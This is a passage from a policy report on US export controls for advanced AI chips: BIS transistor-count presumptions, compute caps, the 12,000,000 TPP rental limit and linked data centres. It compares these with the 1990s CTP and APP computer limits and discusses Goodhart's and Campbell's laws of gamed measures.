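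In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), factories and the companies that package and test chips must presume that certain products fall in 3A090.a, the strictest tier. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that the presumption covers logic chips made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a finer one, or with non-planar transistors. The factory must also presume that the chip's designer intended it for data centres. Many of the chips this covers are harmless, such as phone processors, so BIS provided three ways to overcome the presumption:

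- **Trusted designer.** BIS has approved the company that designed the chip, or the company qualifies as an authorised designer.
- **Count by the factory.** The factory packages the chip itself and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **Count by a packager.** A packaging company on a list approved by BIS makes the same attestation.

BIS lets the factory estimate the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. The factory has both figures without needing to understand the design. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the rule raises the limit to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, because ordinary chips gain transistors every year.

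Transistor count is only a rough guide to TPP. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres. A chip of the same kind with just under 30 billion would occupy about 305 square millimetres and, if it devoted the same share of its area to arithmetic, would have a TPP of about 5,900, well above the licence threshold of 4,800. A chip that 3A090.a covers could therefore pass the transistor test. The attestation removes the presumption, but it presumably does not help a factory that knows the chip's real TPP.

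In November 2026 BIS narrowed these routes. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, says the change targeted Chinese investors who set up front companies in Southeast Asia. Such a company could split a design so that each chip stayed below the transistor limit, then order the chips from a factory in South Korea or Taiwan.

BIS responded by closing both transistor-count routes to designers located in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, and to designers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these countries. Such a designer must become an approved or authorised designer, or the factory needs a licence. According to the *Electronic Times* report, small design companies without approved status had been the main users of these routes, and six of the 24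 approved packagers are South Korean.

The new policy stops the front companies from passing the test by splitting their chips. It also burdens a Singaporean start-up that designs a car chip and has no connection to China. Once designers could plan around a measure that any factory could apply, BIS stopped using it for these countries.

### Caps for countries and companies

In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS tried to cap how much computing power, measured in TPP, each country and company could buy. A few large chips and many small ones count the same toward a cap if their combined TPP is equal and both kinds are powerful enough for the rule to cover them.

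BIS divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies faced few limits. China and other countries under an arms embargo stayed under a presumption of denial. Every other country received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 49,900 H100s or H200s. A single buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using any of its country's allocation.

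For these small purchases, the seller had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more (about 200 H100s), according to JD Supra. The buyer had to tell BIS when it reached the yearly maximum.

Companies could also apply for validated end user status, which required them to meet security requirements. BIS explained in its answers to exporters that chips approved under an ordinary licence would count against the host country's allocation, while a company with national validated end user status would get its own allocation in that country. A large cloud company could therefore build data centres in a country that had used up its general allocation. The company's own cap would have grown to about 320,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027.

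The industry association for American chipmakers objected to nearly all of this. SIA (2025) called the rule "poorly calibrated" and "uninformed by accurate data", and complained that the administration had drawn it up in its last days without formal consultation. It also said BIS's claim that the rule would not affect the vast majority of AI technology was "simply incorrect". The association's members stood to lose sales, but its worry about fixed totals was reasonable. The allocation of 790 million TPP would have bought 49,900 H200s but only about 14,600 B300s. Much of a B300's TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, so a country that used its allocation on B300s would have got a third less 8-bit speed than if it had bought H200s.

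The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the rule "has never been enforced", so there is no evidence on whether such caps would have worked or how companies would have tried to get round them.

### The limit of 12,000,000 TPP on rented computing

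In the same document, BIS introduced a different kind of total. Chinese companies had for years been able to rent chips that they could not buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations. BIS confirmed this in 2014.

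BIS controls the chips on their way to the data centre rather than reversing that opinion outright. A seller anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, the control also covers later changes of use, so a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips may need a licence even if it was not a party to the original export. BIS reviews applications case by case.

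The limit translates into these numbers of chips:

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the limit | Combined 8-bit speed (million TOPS) | Combined memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 1.5 | 3,634 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 1.5 | 2,664 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 1.0 | 1,776 |

A customer therefore gets the most 8-bit arithmetic or memory bandwidth from an allowance of 12,000,000 TPP by renting H200s, the oldest of the three. The table omits the H20 because the control applies to chips in 3A090 and computers containing them, and the H20 falls outside that entry. A foreign data centre could presumably rent any number of H20s to Chinese companies without reaching the limit.

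These amounts are small for a large developer but not trivial. DeepSeek trained V3 in about 57 days on 2,048 H800s, with a combined TPP of 32.4 million. At the same efficiency, 757 H200s would need about five months for the same run. The limit would slow down a company trying to repeat DeepSeek's result and make it nearly impossible to train a much larger model.

*China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes how a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance gained the use of more than 2,000 B200s in a Norwegian data centre run by the British company Nscale. Those chips total at least 72 million TPP, six times the limit. The subsidiary supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. A data centre that already provides more than the limit has 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. If it continues without one, it may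 face restrictions on future exports.

ByteDance may be exempt from the licence requirement, which does not apply to "commercial recommender systems". These choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, and TikTok depends on one. The exemption depends on how the customer uses the chips, and the same B200s could run a recommender by day and train a language model at night. The data centre operator would have to find out what the customer was using them for.

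BIS now also requires a licence to export these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there too high. Sales to buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports them.

### Whether splitting sites escapes the limit

BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers" so that operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading chips over several sites that each stay below 12,000,000 TPP. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that an operator connects so that they pool their computers, share work and hold copies of the same data. Two buildings that a cloud company runs as one system therefore count together, even if they are in different countries.

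Splitting chips across data centres can still avoid the limit if the sites are truly separate. Ten unlinked data centres could each provide 757 H200s, or 7,570 chips and nearly 120 million TPP in total. The law firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. A careful operator would do this to comply, but it would also be the first step in getting round the limit.

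How much the customer gains from ten separate sites depends on the work. A company that runs a finished chatbot can put a copy of the model at each site and send each user to one of them. The sites don't need to exchange data to answer users, so the company loses little by keeping them separate. In an ordinary training run, the chips must exchange data constantly, so the customer would have to connect the sites, and BIS could then argue that they had become linked.

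Training in which a model learns from its own answers falls in between. Separate sites can generate the answers independently, and need only receive new weights occasionally and send back the results. A Chinese developer would have a strong incentive to find out whether such transfers make data centres "linked", which the definition leaves unclear.

The definition also leaves open what happens when one customer rents from ten unrelated companies. BIS applies the limit to the data centre, not to the customer's total, so each operator could stay below 12,000,000 TPP without knowing about the other nine. It is also unclear whether the limit covers a data centre's Chinese customers together or separately, because BIS refers in one place to computing power for "companies" and in another to power for "an entity" with headquarters in China. If the limit applied to each entity separately, one data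 centre could serve several Chinese customers at just under 12,000,000 TPP each. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, and Morrison Foerster name the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as key issues to raise.

### Attempts to write a limit into law

BIS set all these figures by regulation and can change them without asking Congress. Some members of Congress wanted to remove that freedom. In October 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its version of the annual defence bill. The Act would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China, and it declared that the government should deny licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Congress dropped the Act from the final bill in December, but BIS's January 2026 conditions on American supply resemble its requirement to serve American buyers first.

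That same month a group of senators introduced the SAFE CHIPS Act, which would have barred BIS for 30 months from licensing any chip more powerful than those it then allowed China to buy. In January 2026 a House committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block chip sales much as it can with arms sales. Nvidia's licensed sales in the autumn of 2026 imply that no statutory ban on the H200 was in force then.

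The bills' supporters wanted to stop BIS from moving the H200 to case-by-case review, and a statutory limit of 4,800 would have done so. It would also have written into law a number that BIS chose to fit a chip from 2020. The peak 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips has doubled about every 1.4 years, so Congress would have had to keep amending the law or accept that it covered a larger number of ordinary chips each year.

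## Earlier computer export limits and the general problem of gamed measures

Congress had tried once before to make it harder for officials to loosen a limit on computing power. In the 1990s the US government controlled exports of whole computers, which it rated by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP). A law of November 1997 required the president to justify to Congress every increase in the limit for countries such as China and Russia. The limit still kept rising because ordinary computers kept exceeding it.

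### Composite Theoretical Performance

The Commerce Department used CTP from 1991 to 2006 and expressed it in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like TPP, it was a peak figure that exporters calculated from a machine's design. The audit office of the US Congress (GAO 1998) noted that a higher CTP meant more raw speed in principle, but that CTP did not measure how fast a machine ran a particular program.

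CTP also took account of bit length. The exporter multiplied the number of operations per second by 1/3 + (bit length ÷ 96), so a 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. If a processor could do either one 64-bit operation or four 16-bit operations in the same time, its CTP would be twice as high in the 16-bit format, while its TPP would be the same in both. Cheap desktop processors came to include circuits of this kind for video and sound. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), counting these circuits overstated the machines' scientific performance by up to a factor of two.

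The table shows the level above which a sale to a civilian buyer in China or Russia needed a licence. The figures come from GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) and *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002).

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| From January 1996 | 7,000 |
| Just before August 2000 | 20,000 |
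| From August 2000 | 28,000 |
| Just before January 2002 | 85,000 |
| Announced January 2002 | 190,000 |

Over those six years the limit doubled about every 15 months.

Officials set the August 2000 limit at 28,000 MTOPS because they expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001. They argued that nobody could control products that companies made in the tens of thousands each month. GAO objected that the president's report to Congress covered only 22 of 172 known military uses for computers up to the new limit, and did not assess how any of those uses would affect national security.

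GAO was right that sales forecasts don't show what weapons work a computer makes possible. But a limit below the performance of mass-market computers would have required licences for machines that a determined buyer could get almost anywhere.

### Clusters of uncontrolled machines

GAO's more basic complaint was that the limit applied to one computer at a time, so a buyer could link many computers that needed no licence. A technical advisory committee to the Commerce Department reported in May 1999 that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit of August 2000. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, confirmed the figure in February 2000 and warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

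Clusters had weaknesses. Livermore found that they performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers, although linking the machines added only 10% to 30% to their cost. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said a cluster was harder to run than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of the scheduling that a manufacturer's software would automate. Some programs cannot be split among machines. GAO warned against adding up the MTOPS of the machines in a cluster, because the total leaves out the time they spend distributing tasks and exchanging results.

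Two years later the Bush administration cited clusters to support raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, an increase that GAO found "not adequately justified", according to IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions*.

BIS faced the same problem in 2023, when it worried that buyers would combine many small AI chips, and it responded by adding performance density as a measure. By then it had more control over the parts, because a few designers and one Taiwanese manufacturer supplied most of the world's efficient AI chips, whereas companies in many countries could assemble the personal computers used in clusters in 2000.

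### Adjusted Peak Performance

In April 2006 BIS replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinated their export controls, had adopted the previous December. APP is measured in weighted teraflops (WT):

APP = weight × peak 64-bit operations per second (in trillions), added up over all the processors in the computer.

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply a single instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. BIS based the weights on the share of peak speed that each kind of machine achieved on real programs and benchmarks. Unlike TPP, APP therefore roughly corrects for the gap between peak and achieved speed.

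APP counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, so a chip without 64-bit circuits scores zero no matter how well it runs AI. BIS excluded shorter numbers in 2006 because counting them inflated the ratings of machines for scientific work. By 2022 it was worried about AI, which relies on shorter numbers, so it wrote a measure that gave them full credit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not add together the performance of servers in ordinary clusters. *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (BIS, 2006) gives the example of a server with four processors, each of which completes 2.6 billion cycles a second and two operations per cycle. The server therefore performs 0.0208 trillion operations a second, which gives a rating of 0.00624 WT at a weight of 0.3. A cluster of these servers joined by Ethernet has the same rating, however many servers it contains. Cray's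 XT3 supercomputer used processors of the same speed but joined them with a network of Cray's own design, so all of them counted. With 1,024 processors, it rated 1.6 WT, more than twice the limit of 0.75 WT.

BIS was therefore controlling only the specialised machines that few companies could build. It said the 0.75 WT limit reflected what Chinese clusters on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers could already do.

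Ordinary computers caught up with APP limits too. By early 2023, large database servers were close to the limit of 29 WT. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised it to 70 WT from 14 March 2023, which the member states thought would leave room for "a few years' growth". On 18 October 2023, the day after BIS announced the new limits on AI chips, its *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised a separate limit, for software and technology used to develop and make computers, from 15 to 24 WT. Manufacturers could already join eight processors without special know-how, and BIS expected single processors to reach 2 WT within a year, which would bring a group of eight to 16 WT, above the old limit.

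### Overtaken or designed around

The limits on CTP and APP became outdated because computers got faster for customers everywhere. GAO's 2000 report describes no manufacturer that built a computer to rate just below a limit. A company would have had little reason to do so, since it could expect the limit to rise within a year or two. BIS has left the TPP thresholds of October 2023 in place, so companies have had more time to recover the cost of designing a chip specially for China.

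When technical progress brings ordinary products above a limit, exporters have to apply for licences for them, and officials can solve the problem by raising the limit. If producers have instead designed products to stay just below the limit, it covers too little, and raising it would make matters worse. Lowering it may lead to another design just below the new limit, so officials usually have to measure something else as well.

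Technology can outpace a rule, and companies can design around the same rule. The RTX 4090 passed a TPP of 4,800 through ordinary progress, while Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just under 2,400.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists met this problem in the early 1970s, when central banks tried to control inflation by controlling the money supply. There are several ways to measure the money supply, and each country chose the one that had tracked national income most closely. By 1975 many of the measures no longer tracked income well, and the ones central banks had chosen tended to be the worst.

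At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The remark appears in Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*. In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave a more general version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

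The regularity behind a limit on TPP was that chips with more arithmetic also had faster memory. It held for three generations of Nvidia's best data-centre chips and failed for the H20, which Nvidia designed under the limit:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 0.9 |
| A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 |

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics in 1976. In the reprinted text, Campbell (2011) argues that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell called the evidence "predominantly anecdotal". Soviet factories with production targets set by weight made only their heaviest goods, such as the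 largest nails, while those with targets set by number made the smallest.

In another of Campbell's examples, companies in Texarkana taught struggling schoolchildren and were paid according to the children's gains on a test. The companies taught the answers to questions on the final test and argued that raising scores on it was the agreed goal, much as Nvidia argued that the A800 met the government's "clear test". Nvidia's position is stronger because it had promised only to obey the rules, whereas the companies had not done the job they took on.

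A measure can also become inaccurate without anybody trying to exploit it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways a metric can fail when people optimize for it, including adversarial cases, in which people exploit the metric for their own goals. CTP, by contrast, became less accurate mostly because engineers changed how processors worked for reasons unrelated to exports. Experts who met in December 1997 found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two, and they expected the gap to widen.

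Asking whether the same product would exist without the rule is a practical way to tell drift from exploitation. The B300's extra 4-bit speed raises its TPP, but Nvidia sells the chip to customers who face no limit, so the effect is drift. The H20 is an example of exploitation because Nvidia made it to fit the limit.

### Heavier cars in Japan

Only a handful of chips have been released just below an American limit, too few for much statistical analysis. Japan's fuel-economy rules for cars provide better data. A carmaker's fleet must meet a minimum average fuel economy, and the requirement falls in steps as cars get heavier. A carmaker can therefore get an easier target for a car just below a weight threshold by adding a few kilograms.

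Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined the new cars on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,100 and 1,700 versions each year. They grouped the cars by weight into 10-kilogram bands. Through 2008, the bands at the steps had more than twice as many cars as those around them. In 2009 the government introduced a new schedule, with most steps 120 kilograms apart instead of 250, and the clusters moved to the new steps. This is strong evidence that the rule caused the clusters, because clusters around popular car sizes would not be expected to move when the schedule changed.

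Ito and Sallee drew a smooth curve through the groups away from the steps and treated the surplus above it at each step as cars whose makers had added weight. They estimate that the rule made 10% of the cars heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which the government wanted to reduce, and are more dangerous to other people in a crash. Ito and Sallee put the cost of the extra weight at roughly $1 billion a year. Their figures count each version of a car once, regardless of sales, so the share of cars on the road could be higher or lower than 10%.

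Weight in the Japanese rule works much like die area in performance density. Regulators do not want heavier cars or larger dies, but a company that increases either one faces an easier limit. However, Ito and Sallee found that linking the target to weight spread compliance costs more evenly, because large cars did not have to meet the same target as small ones. BIS similarly used density to leave older, less efficient chips such as the V100 out of the controls.

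### A sharp line or a sliding scale

A sharp line gives a large reward for a small change, as with the TPP of 2,400 that the H20 stays just under.

BIS could instead lower the permitted density gradually, for example in a straight line from 3.2 at a TPP of 1,600 to 1.6 at a TPP of 3,200. The best uncontrolled chip on the H20's die would then have a TPP of about 2,150 instead of just under 2,400. One extra unit of TPP would no longer double the silicon a designer needed, but Nvidia would still have good reason to design a chip exactly at the limit.

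Since 2012, American fuel-economy standards have used a sliding scale based on the area between a car's wheels, so every small enlargement earns a slightly easier target. Ito and Sallee's theory predicts that companies will distort their products under a sliding scale too. This distortion is harder for officials to detect because there are no thresholds where products would cluster.

A licensing rule also has to produce a yes or no for each sale. A sliding scale works better where BIS limits quantities, as it does by capping aggregate TPP, because a customer can then have many weak chips or a few strong ones.

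### One measure or several

Campbell thought that using several indicators, all acknowledged to be imperfect, would reduce the problem, but noted that another scholar, Ridgeway, doubted it. For export limits, much depends on how the rule combines the measures. Adding a second measure made the October 2022 test easier to avoid. The paired ceilings of January 2026 make it harder for a designer to trade one figure for the other.

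Each added measure makes the rule more work to apply and brings in more products that it was not meant to control. When BIS looked for a successor to CTP, it considered formulas that included memory or interconnect bandwidth. It rejected the alternatives because they raised problems of definition or required manufacturers to supply even more confidential data than CTP did. The guide to APP says that a rating system must be easy to complete, independent of software and open to government audit, and must produce a single number.

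Those are good reasons for a simple formula, but it also leaves out factors that affect performance. GAO criticised CTP for ignoring memory access times and the connections between processors, and critics of TPP later made much the same complaint.

### A published formula or official discretion

A published formula lets a company work out whether export controls will cover a chip before it spends years and large sums developing it, and the formula applies equally to competitors. But because the limit is known in advance, a designer can aim just below it.

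A vague standard, such as Raimondo's "no AI special sauce", is harder to design around. But a company might learn only after finishing a chip that it cannot sell it, and a cautious company might give up sales that officials would have allowed. Large companies can ask officials in advance more easily than small ones. Officials can also use their discretion to protect their own record. Goodhart observed that authorities with a target may overlook manipulation so that they can claim success.

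Keeping a precise number private may not work for long. BIS left a memory threshold unpublished in April 2025, but Nvidia was reportedly soon designing chips to fit it.

The 1997 law combined a performance threshold with official discretion. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling certain computers to countries such as China, and if the Defense, Energy or State Department objected in writing within 10 days, the sale needed a licence. In late 2000 notification began at 12,500 MTOPS and the ordinary licence requirement at 28,000, so officials could review sales of computers between the two levels. That range disappeared in February 2001, when the notification level also rose to 28,000. BIS brought the idea back for chips in 2023 with its 25-day notification.

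### Fixed limits or scheduled updates

The experts who met in 1997 recommended reviewing any export measure every two years. GAO's 2000 report describes two ways to make the updates more automatic:

- **Sales.** Every six months, the Commerce Secretary would determine which processors had recently gone into mass production and set the limit at a multiple of their performance.
- **Rankings.** A computer would need a licence if it was fast enough to appear on the list of the world's 500 most powerful.

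Either method would stop a limit from covering more and more ordinary machines and let companies roughly predict the next change, but wouldn't help against a product designed to score low on the measure. A US official also objected that an index based on sales would have nothing to do with national security.

That objection is strongest when the government wants to prevent a specific use. A weapons calculation that needs 25,000 MTOPS still needs 25,000 MTOPS after desktop computers improve. In the study behind the president's report, 47 military uses ran on computers rated between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS. The August 2000 increase removed the licence requirement for civilian buyers of those machines. If the aim is instead to keep American computers ahead of everyone else's, a limit that rises with the market makes more sense.

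A schedule also lets buyers time their purchases. They can stock up before a limit tightens, or wait if it is due to loosen.

Requiring political approval slows updates but does not necessarily make them better reasoned. BIS published the change to 70 WT in February 2023, but it took effect in March because the 1997 law required a report to Congress 60 days before an increase. GAO found the 2000 and 2002 reports inadequate, and its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the case for the first APP limit also did not fully meet the law's requirements. The government still put all of those limits into effect.
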